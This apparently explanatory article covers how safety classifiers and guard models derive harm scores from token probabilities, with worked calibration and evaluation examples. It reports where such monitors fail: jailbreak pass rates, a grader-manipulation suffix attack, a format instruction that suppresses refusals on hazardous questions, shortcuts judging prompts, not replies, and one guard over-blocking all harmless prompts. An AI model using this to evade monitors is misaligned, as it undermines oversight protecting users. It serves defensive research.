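# Explaining safety classifiers with a language model's own output probabilities

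## Next-token probabilities, safety classifiers and what counts as an explanation

A safety classifier is a program that judges whether a text is harmful. The text may be a user's request to a chatbot, the chatbot's finished reply, or a reply still being generated. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to block requests for malware or weapons instructions, including requests the chatbot would answer despite its training to refuse them.

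Many of these classifiers are language models, or small additions to one. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Researchers use those probabilities to score risk, to sort texts into readable categories, and to try to explain why a classifier or chatbot behaved as it did. Most of the published experiments use open models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the leading commercial systems may behave differently.

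### From hidden state to probability

At each position in a text, each layer of a language model produces a hidden state, a list of usually thousands of numbers. The output layer multiplies the last layer's hidden state by a grid of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a raw score called a logit. This step is linear, which matters later for reading earlier layers. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

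A toy model with a two-number hidden state and four tokens is enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose a harmless request produces the hidden state (1, 2) and a harmful one produces (0.5, 2.5).

| Token | Weights | Logit, harmless | Probability, harmless | Logit, harmful | Probability, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | (1, 1) | 3.0 | 0.644 | 3.0 | 0.660 |
| Here | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0.237 | 1.0 | 0.089 |
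| Sorry | (−1, 1) | 1.0 | 0.087 | 2.0 | 0.243 |
| The | (2, −1) | 0.0 | 0.032 | −1.5 | 0.007 |

For "Sorry" on the harmless request, the logit is 1 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = 1. The exponentials of the four logits are 20.09, 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 31.19 before rounding. The probability of "Sorry" is therefore 2.72 / 31.19, or about 0.087.

"Sure" is the most likely opening in both cases, so someone who reads only the replies will probably not notice that the probability of "Sorry" has nearly tripled. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in the chat model Llama 2, where refusal tokens tend to get higher logits on toxic prompts even when the model answers. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) use "dark knowledge", an older machine-learning term, for the information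 in the distribution beyond its top token.

Small probabilities are hard to compare, so many methods convert them to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). An increase from 0.001 to 0.01 is only 0.009 in probability but 2.3 in log-odds. In the toy model, the log-odds of "Sorry" rise from −2.35 to −1.14. The log-odds of one token against another are the difference between their logits. The logit for "Sure" is higher than the logit for "Sorry" by 2.0 on the harmless request and by 1.0 on the harmful one. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so in principle a single logit has no fixed meaning. Hu and colleagues still got better results from raw logits than from probabilities in their simplest detectors.

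A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and a service or method often keeps only the top-k probabilities, the k largest. With k = 2, the toy record for the harmful request contains "Sure" and "Sorry". The record for the harmless request contains "Sure" and "Here", so the probability of "Sorry" is known only to be at most the leftover 0.119. Short lists can still be informative. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a software toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, finds that "I" has an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of Llama-3 8B Instruct's replies to a set of harmful requests. That model's refusals usually open with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so "I" is a useful proxy for refusal there. It might be a poor one in a model whose replies usually open differently, since many helpful replies also begin with "I".

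### Forecast, tendency or verdict

Suppose three models each assign a token a probability of 0.24. The models calculate this number the same way, but its meaning depends on how the developers trained each model and what the user asked it.

A base model has only learned to continue text, so its probabilities are forecasts of text. If it assigns "Sorry" a probability of 0.24 after a harmful request, that means roughly that, in writing like the training data, "Sorry" follows such a request about a quarter of the time. Even a perfect forecast of text can mislead about the world. For example, *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites the finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

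Chat models get further training, which teaches them to imitate example replies and favor replies that people prefer. Their probabilities then describe what the model itself tends to write. If a user sampled 100 replies without adjusting the distribution, about 24 would open with "Sorry". *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this training changes the probabilities. When writing their own text, chat models gave the top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. Chat models were also worse than base models at predicting text they hadn't written, even text from other chat assistants, and further training on the target text did not close the gap.

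The first token only partly indicates how likely a model is to refuse. Hu and colleagues drew 100 replies from Llama 2 to each of 200 prompts and compared the share of refusals with the logit of "Sorry". When they split each measure at its median, the two mostly agreed on which prompts were toxic, but they were only weakly correlated.

A guard model answers a question about a text, and the probability of its answer serves as a verdict. Granite Guardian, built at IBM (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), receives a message and a written definition of a risk, and must reply "Yes" or "No". Wagner and Abend object to reading an answer's probability as the chance that the answer is correct, such as taking 0.9 on "Yes" to mean a 90% chance that the message is harmful. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model that must predict the next toss and scores a point for each correct answer does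 best by always answering "heads", so the ideal probability for that token is 1, not 0.7. They consider the common finding of overconfidence in such models a category error, and argue that anyone who wants a probability should have the model write one out as part of its answer.

The objection has less force against a guard model than against a general chatbot. Developers typically train guards on labelled texts with a cross-entropy loss, which penalises the model more when it gives the correct label less probability. In theory, that loss is lowest when the probability of "Yes" equals the share of similar texts that the labellers marked as harmful. Training therefore pushes the probability towards a frequency, though it is the frequency of a label under one company's policy, and a real guard's probability may be far from it.

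### Where a classifier sits

The simplest arrangement is a separate guard model, which reads the conversation and writes its judgement as text. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team describes a guard model that labels a text safe, controversial or unsafe and names a category such as violence or self-harm. For replies, it also adds a line on whether the chatbot refused. A separate guard works with any chatbot, including one whose internals are inaccessible, but it means running a second model on every message.

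A detector can instead attach to the protected model, the one that answers the user, and reuse numbers it already computes. Hu and colleagues fit a small formula to the logits of the first reply token. Lee and colleagues compare the first-token probabilities with those from known harmful requests. Both methods can block a request before the reply begins. Other detectors are probes, small classifiers that read hidden states and add almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on defences against jailbreaks, puts a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. This takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, several orders of magnitude fewer than even a small external classifier uses.

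Neither a guard that waits for the whole reply nor a detector that stops at the first token can step in halfway through. A streaming monitor does: as *FreoStream* (2026) defines it, the monitor judges each new token in light of the request and the reply so far, then lets the reply continue or blocks it. The monitor may be a separate model or a probe on the protected one. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, built theirs as a separate model of 0.8 billion parameters and replaced its output layer with a grid of just two rows, safe and unsafe:

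p(unsafe at position t) = softmax(W·h + b), taking the "unsafe" entry,

where h is the hidden state at position t, W the two-row grid and b a pair of constants. This is the toy calculation again with two labels in place of four words, so the output is a verdict at every token and not a next-token probability in the strict sense. The monitor stops the reply when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70.

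A monitor that judges unfinished replies can make two more kinds of error. It can flag a reply that would have stayed harmless, or flag a harmful one only after the user has read the harmful part. For example, an opening sentence about synthesising a compound could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a recipe, and the text so far does not determine which.

### Measures of performance

A safety classifier usually produces a score, and its operator picks a threshold above which it flags the input. Suppose it receives 100 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones, and flags 80 of the harmful and 20 of the harmless. Its true positive rate, or recall, is 80%, and its false positive rate is 2%. If the operator lowers the threshold, each rate either rises or stays the same.

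Because most real traffic is harmless, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If 1,000 of a million prompts are harmful, a classifier with an 80% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate catches 800 of them and raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 13 is correct. If a stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate to 0.1% and the true positive rate to 40%, the classifier raises 400 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so nearly three in ten are correct. This is why much of the research reports detection at a fixed 0.1% false positive rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses similarly strict thresholds, which refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

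A classifier's performance at low false positive rates can be quite different from its average performance. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a safety classifier caught 40.0% of harmful texts at a 1% false positive rate when it answered directly, but only 13.8% when it reasoned in writing first, although reasoning raised its overall accuracy. Results at such low rates also depend on very few examples. The main test set of Hu and colleagues has 4,721 harmless prompts, so a 0.1% limit allows four false alarms, and one unusual prompt can change the result.

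A threshold's false positive rate also changes on new data. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) studies models that judge images. Its thresholds, set for a 5% false positive rate, gave about 6% on test data from the same benchmark and 16 to 17% on a different one. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives much lower rates, 0.04% and 0.01%, for monitoring the replies of two models on five supposedly harmless datasets that nobody had fully checked for unsafe content.

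AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful text scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. The larger Granite Guardian reaches 0.871 on a pool of public test sets. A streaming monitor scores every token, so computing its AUC requires first reducing each reply's scores to one number. The *SingProbe Technical Report* uses the highest score.

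AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten leaves it unchanged, even though a stated risk of 90% becomes 9%. Two other measures depend on the values themselves. One is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability of harm and the true label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). A score of 0.9 on a harmful text gives a squared gap of 0.01, and a score of 0.8 on a harmless one gives 0.64, for an average of 0.325. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

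Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence, meaning the probability of whichever label the classifier chose, and compares each group's average confidence with the share it got right:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

If a classifier makes ten predictions at 0.95 confidence and gets seven right, and makes ten at 0.65 and gets six right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.25 and 0.05. Each group has half the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.15. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the ECE of nine guard models on twelve datasets. The lowest average ECE was 0.144 for judging prompts and 0.114 for judging replies, and several guards made most of their predictions with over 90%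 confidence. Newer designs do somewhat better. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report an ECE of 0.0875 for their own guard and 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard.

A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. If one text in ten is harmful, a program that gives every text a 10% risk has an ECE of zero and an AUC of 0.5.

### Prediction, description and reasons

All of these measures compare a classifier's output with the right answer, but an explanation has to account for the output whether or not it is right. People also want explanations for different purposes. Suppose a guard flags a chatbot's reply about fertiliser. An engineer may only want to predict the flag, perhaps from a few token probabilities, and can check the method by counting how often it agrees with the guard on new texts. A human reviewer wants a description in readable categories, such as "unsafe, weapons,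 high confidence", and can check it against the reply and the recorded numbers. Someone else may want to know which parts of the input and which steps of the calculation led to the flag. An explanation is faithful if it reports these correctly. Because an unfaithful explanation can still sound convincing, testing for faithfulness usually means changing the supposed cause to see whether the output changes.

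The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 performed about as well as widely used guards on public tests, but it usually failed to distinguish a harmful reply from a harmless one to the same prompt. Its average F1, a score that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was 72.8 across six public test sets. Llama Guard 3, which is ten times larger, scores 70.5. Lenin and colleagues then built 332 matched pairs, each with one prompt, one reply that turns harmful partway through and one that never does. The guard flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the harmless reply. On the harmful replies, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

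The classifier had largely been judging the prompt. Almost 98% of the unsafe replies in its training data were harmful from the first token, so the prompt was usually enough to get the label right. When the classifier correctly flagged a reply, a category label could have described the reply accurately, and a reviewer would naturally have assumed that the reply was the reason for the flag.

Lek and colleagues found a similar shortcut by feeding prompts to several guards a few words at a time. In one request about a fictional character's credit card, the phrase "credit card details" influenced the verdict most, and moving the phrase elsewhere in the sentence could reverse the verdict.

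## Reading a guard model's verdict from answer tokens, category codes and number grades

A guard model usually reports its verdict as a word, but an operator often needs a score to set a threshold, send doubtful cases to a person, or rank a day's flagged messages. The score comes from the probabilities of the tokens the guard could have answered with. Most guards answer "safe" or "unsafe", or "Yes" or "No". Others answer with a code for a type of harm, or with a number.

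### Two answer tokens, one score

Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models, reads a conversation and writes "safe" or "unsafe", followed in the unsafe case by a category. To get a probability from the first word, Liu and colleagues keep the logits of those two tokens, ignore the rest of the vocabulary and apply softmax to the pair:

p(unsafe) = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − s))),

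where u is the logit of "unsafe" and s the logit of "safe". Only the difference u − s, the log-odds of "unsafe" against "safe", matters. With logits of 14 and 12, the difference is 2 and the probability is 0.88. A difference of zero gives 0.5, and a threshold of 0.9 amounts to requiring a difference of about 2.2.

A score computed from only the "safe" and "unsafe" probabilities can hide the fact that the model was unlikely to give either answer. If a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.30, the score for "unsafe" is 0.60 / 0.90, or 0.67. Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 also give 0.67, although the model then has a 97% chance of writing something else. This should rarely happen with a guard trained to begin its response with one of the two words. It might happen with a general chat model that has only been prompted to act as a guard, so it's worth recording the total probability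 of the answer tokens.

One answer can also have several spellings. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front. Padhi and colleagues therefore score Granite Guardian by adding up the variants among the 20 most likely first tokens:

score(unsafe) = Σ exp(LL(t)), over tokens t that contain "yes",

score(safe) = Σ exp(LL(t)), over tokens t that contain "no",

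p(risk) = score(unsafe) / (score(unsafe) + score(safe)).

LL(t) is the log of the token's probability, so exp(LL(t)) is just the probability itself. Matching ignores capitals and surrounding spaces. (The paper takes the logs of the two sums and applies softmax, which gives the same ratio.)

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "No" | 0.42 |
| "Yes" | 0.40 |
| "yes" | 0.08 |
| "Yes" after a space | 0.07 |
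| "no" | 0.01 |

In this invented case, "Yes" and "No" alone give a risk of 0.40 / 0.82, or 0.49. The sums give 0.55 / 0.98, or 0.56, which is above a 0.5 threshold. The guard would still write "No", because "No" is the most likely token. Padhi and colleagues take the label from the written token and the probability from the sums, so the label and the probability can disagree in close cases.

They also used close cases to choose training data. An early version of the guard scored about 11,000 new examples, and the team sent people the 1,000 with the closest "Yes" and "No" scores. The guard had called 400 of these unsafe and 600 safe.

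Adding up the probabilities of different spellings still leaves out synonyms. A general chat model might give "No" 0.35, "Yes" 0.30 and "Definitely" 0.25. More than half of the probability is then on openings that mean the text is harmful, yet the formula returns 0.46 because it ignores "Definitely". Researchers call this surface form competition. Different wordings of one answer split its probability, so the most likely wording need not belong to the most likely answer. Matching on fragments can also include too many words. Read literally, Granite Guardian's rule would add "Not", "Note" and "Know" to the "No" side. Training a guard on one-word answers reduces both problems, because almost all the probability then goes to the expected words.

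### One probability per named risk

The word "unsafe" alone gives a reviewer little information about what is wrong. Llama Guard outputs a category after "unsafe", so the category's probability is conditional on that word. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.3 and "violence" then has 0.9, the overall probability of an unsafe verdict with violence as the category is 0.27. A reviewer who looks only at the 0.9 will greatly overestimate that probability.

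Granite Guardian checks for one risk at a time, such as social bias, profanity or jailbreaking, so getting probabilities for five risks takes five runs. These probabilities need not add up to 1, so a text can score high for both violence and profanity. Operators can also define new risks, but a plausible score doesn't prove that the guard applies the definition as intended.

QGuard, a method from 2025, asks a model several handwritten questions and reads the "yes" and "no" tokens for each. This gives a readable profile, but errors on individual questions can add up. If a system asks 20 questions, each wrongly answered "yes" for 5% of harmless prompts, and blocks on any "yes", it will block 64% of harmless prompts when the errors are independent. QGuard may combine answers differently, but when Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *SelfGrader*, it blocked every prompt in four harmless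 test sets, including school mathematics problems. It also stopped every attack from six kinds of jailbreak. The researchers attribute its excess caution to the many yes/no questions.

A guard can cover all its categories in one step if each has its own token. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard built at Alibaba that does this with 28 built-in categories, from drug crimes to bad medical advice. Its first output token is a category code, and the probability of that code is the guard's confidence. The operator sets a threshold for each category, and the guard blocks the text if the chosen category's probability reaches its threshold. A children's service could use 0.3 for content that corrupts minors and 0.8 for unlicensed financial advice.

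With a single code, however, similar categories split the probability between them, as synonyms do. Suppose the guard gives an abusive message 0.45 for threats, 0.40 for cyberbullying, 0.10 for abusive curses and 0.05 for safe. The paper's tests use a threshold of 0.5 for prompts. The leading code is below that, so the rule lets the message through even though the harmful categories total 0.95. An operator could avoid this by adding up the probabilities of all the harmful codes first, and using the separate codes only to identify the kind of harm.

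The prompt can also define what a code means. The larger YuFeng-XGuard model, with 8 billion parameters, lets the operator add categories in the prompt, each with a temporary code such as "a". On the developers' own test of new shopping-site rules, it caught 84% of violations, and 99% of its flags were correct. On a second test, where the prompt widened or narrowed a category the model already knew, only 65% of its flags were correct, so the model seems to have more trouble dropping part of an old rule than learning a new one.

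After the code, YuFeng-XGuard can write an explanation. Its training maximises

log P(code | text) + log P(explanation | text, code),

so the model learns to produce a code and then a justification that fits it. The service can stop after one token for speed and ask for the explanation only when someone reviews the case. According to *YuFeng-XGuard*, this training steers the model towards verdicts it can justify. That may be so, but when the guard judges a new text, it fixes the code before it writes a word of explanation. In training, the explanation follows the reference code. In use, it follows whatever code the model chose, so a wrong code invites an argument for the wrong code. Larger language models wrote the training explanations, which means that the guard has learnt to write the kind of justification those models give, and not to report its own calculation.

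Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built a test of 1,993 English and Chinese prompts covering nine categories, and used attack techniques to disguise many of the harmful ones. The table shows how well the guards that name a risk category pick the right one, as F1 scores in per cent.

| Guard | Parameters | Safe or unsafe | Right category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTSafeGuard (OpenAI) | 20 billion | 86.96 | 62.25 |
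| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 88.27 | 53.24 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 billion | 88.24 | 52.62 |
| NemotronGuard (Nvidia) | 8 billion | 85.99 | 27.13 |
| PolyGuard | 8 billion | 91.17 | 16.63 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5 billion | 83.53 | 7.68 |

Of these guards, PolyGuard's larger version is the best at detecting harmful prompts but nearly the worst at identifying the type of harm. Some of the gap may come from guards whose built-in categories don't match the test's nine. That doesn't explain YuFeng-XGuard's category score, which is only just above 50%. Its categories come from S-Eval, which also supplied the test's harmful prompts and was an important part of the guard's training data. A category label is therefore much weaker evidence than the verdict it comes with, and an operator who sets different thresholds for different categories will often apply the wrong one.

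The written explanations did worse still. Wu and colleagues compared the words in each explanation with the passages that annotators had marked as evidence. The larger YuFeng-XGuard scored highest among the guards that write explanations, with an overlap score of 11.68% on prompts and 13.71% on replies. This measure can give a good paraphrase a low score, because the paraphrase may share few words with the passage. Even so, a reviewer will often be unable to find the offending sentence from the explanation.

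### Grades from number tokens

Zhang and colleagues argue that no list of "safe" and "unsafe" words can be complete, so their method, SelfGrader, has the model answer with a number. The numbers form a short, closed list, and because they are ordered, they can indicate a degree of harm as well as a verdict.

The method starts with a prompt that asks a model to grade how malicious a request is, from 0 (completely harmless) to 9 (actively dangerous). The prompt lists kinds of harm and then gives graded examples, which the paper calls anchors. "How can I bake a chocolate cake?" gets a 0, and a question about blackmailing a coworker gets a 9. GPT-5 wrote candidate anchors and filtered them for format, category and severity, and the researchers checked the remaining ones by hand. The prompt ends with the user's request and then "Score:".

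SelfGrader then looks at the next token only. It keeps the logits of the number tokens, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1, and takes the weighted mean:

grade = Σ v × p(v), over the numbers v on the scale.

Suppose the model gives 0 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 9 a probability of 0.2. The grade is the mean, 0 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.3 + 9 × 0.2 = 4.2. A model that is certain of 4 gets nearly the same grade, 4.0, but it rates the request as mildly worrying, while the first model is split between a harmless reading and a very dangerous one. A question about disabling an alarm might produce such a split, depending on whose alarm it is. The mean alone doesn't show this difference, but the standard deviation does, at 4.2 for the split model and 0 for the certain one. An operator could use the standard deviation to send split cases to a person.

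To remove noise from unlikely numbers, SelfGrader keeps only the most probable fifth of the scale before it takes the mean. On a ten-number scale, that leaves two numbers. In the example, they are 0 and 8, so the 0.2 probability on "actively dangerous" is dropped. Rescaling gives the remaining numbers probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, and the grade falls from 4.2 to 3.0.

A second prompt grades the same request for benignness, with 9 now meaning completely safe. SelfGrader flips this grade and averages the two:

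final score = 0.5 × malice grade + 0.5 × (9 − benignness grade).

SelfGrader blocks a request if its final score is above 4.5, the middle of the scale. If the request above gets a benignness grade of 2, its final score is 0.5 × 3.0 + 0.5 × 7.0 = 5.0, so SelfGrader blocks it.

By default, SelfGrader uses the protected model as the grader and gives it these special prompts, whereas some detectors read the first token of the model's ordinary reply. The main experiments use Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a scale from 0 to 100. Each number on the scale must be a single token, because if the model wrote 42 as "4" and "2", the first token would not distinguish 42 from 4. Vicuna-13B has single tokens only for 0 to 9, and SelfGrader let 18.50% of attacks through on that model, compared with 2.51% on Llama-3-8B.

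Removing one part of the method at a time shows roughly what each contributes. The figures below are averages over six kinds of attack and four sets of harmless prompts.

| Version | Attacks that pass the guard | Attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.51% | 0.11% | 1.91% |
| Without anchors | 70.27% | 7.32% | 0.70% |
| Without the benignness prompt | 1.16% | 0.05% | 29.26% |
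| Without the malice prompt | 75.3% | 8.08% | 0.17% |

Far fewer attacks succeed than pass the guard, because Llama-3-8B itself refuses most of the attacks that get through. The 75.3% in the last row is the average of the paper's six results. The paper's summary lists 48.47%, which is the sum of the six success rates and looks like a mistake.

Without the benignness prompt, the method blocks 77% of harmless programming tasks. Without the malice prompt, it lets most attacks through. A model that tends to give high grades, or to agree with whatever quality the prompt asks about, would make both mistakes. Flipping the benignness grade before averaging cancels this tendency. If the model answers 7 to everything, the malice grade is 7, the flipped benignness grade is 2, and the average is 4.5, the middle of the scale. The cancellation depends on equal weights. When Zhang and colleagues lowered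 the malice prompt's weight from 0.5 to 0.4, the share of handwritten jailbreaks passing the guard rose from 1.3% to 36.9%. When they raised it to 0.6, the share of borderline harmless prompts blocked rose from 6.3% to 13.8%. They tested these weights on prompts that also count towards the main results, so performance on new traffic may be worse.

The anchors matter more than how many numbers the scale has. A scale of 101 numbers let through 70.27% of attacks without anchors and 2.51% with them. With anchors, a scale of just two numbers let through 11.07%, and a scale of 1,000 let through 2.17%.

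Zhang and colleagues also showed that they could change SelfGrader's grades by editing its prompt. They added medical questions to the list of harms and included anchors that gave such questions high malice grades. The share of MedQA exam questions that SelfGrader blocked rose from 0.42% to 94.31%, while the share of ordinary requests it blocked barely changed (1.36% to 1.40%). The prompt produced this change without the model learning anything new about medicine. A grade of 8 means "closer to the examples labelled dangerous in this prompt" and has no meaning apart from the prompt. This makes the method easy to adapt, but two operators with different anchors can't compare their grades.

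According to a theorem in the paper, with enough suitable anchors, the grade will probably fall within a certain distance of the true grade under the operator's rules. Part of that distance is the length of the scale times the sum of two errors, the model's error in inferring the rules from the anchors and its error in applying them. If those errors add up to 0.05, a grade on a scale from 0 to 100 could be off by 5 points, before counting any mislabelled anchors. The theorem explains why good anchors should help, but an operator can't calculate an error bar from it without estimating those two errors.

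An attacker may also try to manipulate the grade directly. Zhang and colleagues searched for a string that makes the model more likely to write "0" and added it to jailbreaks. None of these jailbreaks got past SelfGrader. One reason may be that "0" means harmless in one of SelfGrader's prompts and extremely dangerous in the other. But similar strings aimed at Llama Guard's own "allow" token hardly helped jailbreaks against that guard either, so the attack was probably weak. A search that targeted both grading prompts at once would be a harder test.

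### When the answer format changes the answer

All of these methods treat the first token as the model's answer. A chat model might open with "No doubt about it" and go on to call the text harmful, but a first-token reading would count that as "No". It might also open with "Based on" and give its verdict a sentence later. For numerical grades, Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from also including later positions, where the model may be writing formatting or an explanation.

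The usual remedy is an instruction, such as Granite Guardian's requirement to answer "Yes" or "No". This makes the first token easier to read, but it can also change the model's behavior. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked Llama-3.1-8B each question ten times without the answer options, then selected 154 questions that it had refused more than half the time but answered correctly in multiple-choice form.

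The researchers measured refusal by the probability of "I" as the first token. The model began 99.5% of its refusals to the open questions with "I", but only 1.7% of its other replies. When they restored the options but gave no instruction about format, the probability of "I" was about 0.5. When they told the model to reply with only a letter, the probability of "I" fell to about 0.05 and that of the correct letter rose to about 0.75. Three wordings of the instruction had similar effects, and so did moving it from the system prompt to the user's message. With a sentence that only announced a multiple-choice question, the probability of "I" was still 0.34 to 0.52.

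The model therefore had both the knowledge to answer and a tendency to refuse, and one line about format determined which appeared. Further evidence comes from disabling attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. When Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten heads that most favoured the answer letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and that of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling ten random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. The tendency to refuse thus recovered only slightly, and it did not recover in Qwen3-8B, although the format instruction had also made that model commit to a letter.

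An instruction that suppresses refusal mostly helps a guard model, because a guard that declines to grade a harmful message is useless. But when the grader is also the protected model, as in SelfGrader, its grade under a strict format may be a poor guide to whether it would refuse the same request in conversation. This is an inference, since the experiment used exam questions rather than safety judgements. Reading only the permitted answers can also hide a refusal. If "I", as the start of a refusal, has a probability of 0.5, rescaling the probabilities of the four answer letters to add up to 1 will make the result look like an ordinary choice among them.

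### Whether 0.9 means nine in ten

Even when the tokens capture the whole answer, the resulting number can be badly calibrated. The averages that Liu and colleagues report hide large differences between datasets. The first Llama Guard had an expected calibration error of 0.09 on OpenAI's moderation test and 0.681 on the HarmBench prompts, all of which are harmful. A guard with a good F1 score can still be badly calibrated. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 0.349.

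Part of the problem is that a guard can favor one verdict before it receives any content. When Liu and colleagues gave each guard a message containing only a space, WildGuard assigned a 99.5% probability to "safe", the first Llama Guard 75.5%, and one version of Aegis-Guard 29.4%. They tried two main fixes.

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant chosen on labelled examples. With a constant of 2, a logit difference of 4 becomes 2, and the probability of "unsafe" falls from 0.98 to 0.88. This moves overconfident scores closer to 0.5 without changing any verdict at the 0.5 threshold. Temperature scaling usually helped a little. For replies, the first Llama Guard's average error fell from 0.227 to 0.194.

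Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. It divides each answer's probability by the probability the same answer gets when the input is a single space, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the first Llama Guard gives a text 0.60 for "safe" and 0.40 for "unsafe". Dividing by its probabilities for the space, 0.755 and 0.245, and rescaling raises "unsafe" to 0.67, which changes the verdict to unsafe. On prompts, this correction lowered the average error of most guards but raised WildGuard's from 0.144 to 0.241. WildGuard gives "unsafe" a probability of only 0.005 on the space, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 200. Its error fell from 0.063 to 0.001 on the HarmBench prompts but rose from 0.338 to 0.587 on OpenAI's test, where most prompts are harmless. An operator who tests a correction on a mostly harmful dataset could therefore conclude that it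 works, then use it and wrongly flag many harmless prompts from real users.

A threshold of 0.5 therefore has no special status. In tests by Padhi and colleagues, the smaller Granite Guardian and the largest ShieldGemma, a guard from Google, ranked texts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.782 and 0.772. Judged by their written labels, Granite Guardian caught 74.7% of harmful texts and ShieldGemma caught 29.5%, though ShieldGemma raised far fewer false alarms. ShieldGemma used a narrower definition, "dangerous content", which probably explains some of the difference. But much of it comes from where each guard's threshold falls, and an operator who has the scores can move that threshold.

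Changing the threshold can't fix a score that depends on the wrong text. Liu and colleagues replaced chatbot replies with a single space and asked three Llama Guard models to judge the reply. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones, even though the reply was blank in both cases. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 took the same shortcut of judging the reply by its prompt.

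Lek and colleagues designed their guard to separate the two influences. They start from Bayes' rule:

p(label | prompt, reply) ∝ p(reply | prompt, label) × p(prompt | label) × p(label).

The first factor is how likely the reply is, given the prompt and the label. The second is how likely the prompt is under that label, and the third is how common the label is. A guard that predicts "safe" or "unsafe" directly combines all three into one number, so a suspicious prompt can make it label a harmless reply unsafe. Their guard estimates how well the reply fits a "safe" label and how well it fits an "unsafe" one. It uses the difference as the score instead of a verdict token, so the evidence has to come from the words of the reply.

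## Training a detector on the first token's scores

A protected model scores every possible first token of its reply as part of answering, so a detector can use those scores without asking a guard model for a verdict. The detector learns from labelled examples which scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In 2024 Hu and colleagues built such a detector, MULI (Moderation Using LLM Introspection). They ran it mainly on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and compared it with the guard models of that time, so its results are now of historical interest. It is still a good test case for explanation because every number it uses belongs to a token that people can read.

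### From sampled refusals to one logit

Chat models refuse most toxic prompts, so an obvious measure of a prompt's toxicity is how often the model refuses it. Hu and colleagues estimated this rate from 100 replies to each of 200 prompts, half of them toxic, and counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase. The best threshold on the estimated rate classified 80.5% of the prompts correctly. With only one reply per prompt, accuracy was still 78.0%.

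At a 1% false positive rate, however, the estimate from 100 replies caught no toxic prompts. If Llama 2 refuses a harmless prompt 99.5% of the time, there is a 61% chance that all 100 samples will be refusals. The prompt then gets the highest possible score, so any threshold that flags anything will flag it too. Sampling 100 replies to every message would also be far too slow.

The model's own first-token distribution avoids both problems. It gives the exact probability that a response opens with "Sorry", even if that is one in a million, without sampling. Hu and colleagues therefore replaced the sampled estimate with the logit of one refusal token. The logit of "Sorry" alone classified 81.0% of the prompts correctly, about as well as 100 samples. When the threshold was set to allow no false alarms, the logit of "I" caught 24% of the toxic prompts, "Cannot" 10% and "Sorry" 5%. These last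 figures are uncertain because the test included only 100 harmless prompts.

### A weight for every token

Llama 2 has more than 30,000 tokens, and MULI uses all of them. It converts each token's probability *p* to log-odds and rescales the result with a mean *m* and a standard deviation *s* from the training data:

x = (ln(p / (1 − p)) − m) / s.

It then multiplies each token's x by a weight *w*, and adds up the products and a constant *b*:

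score = b + Σ w × x, over all tokens.

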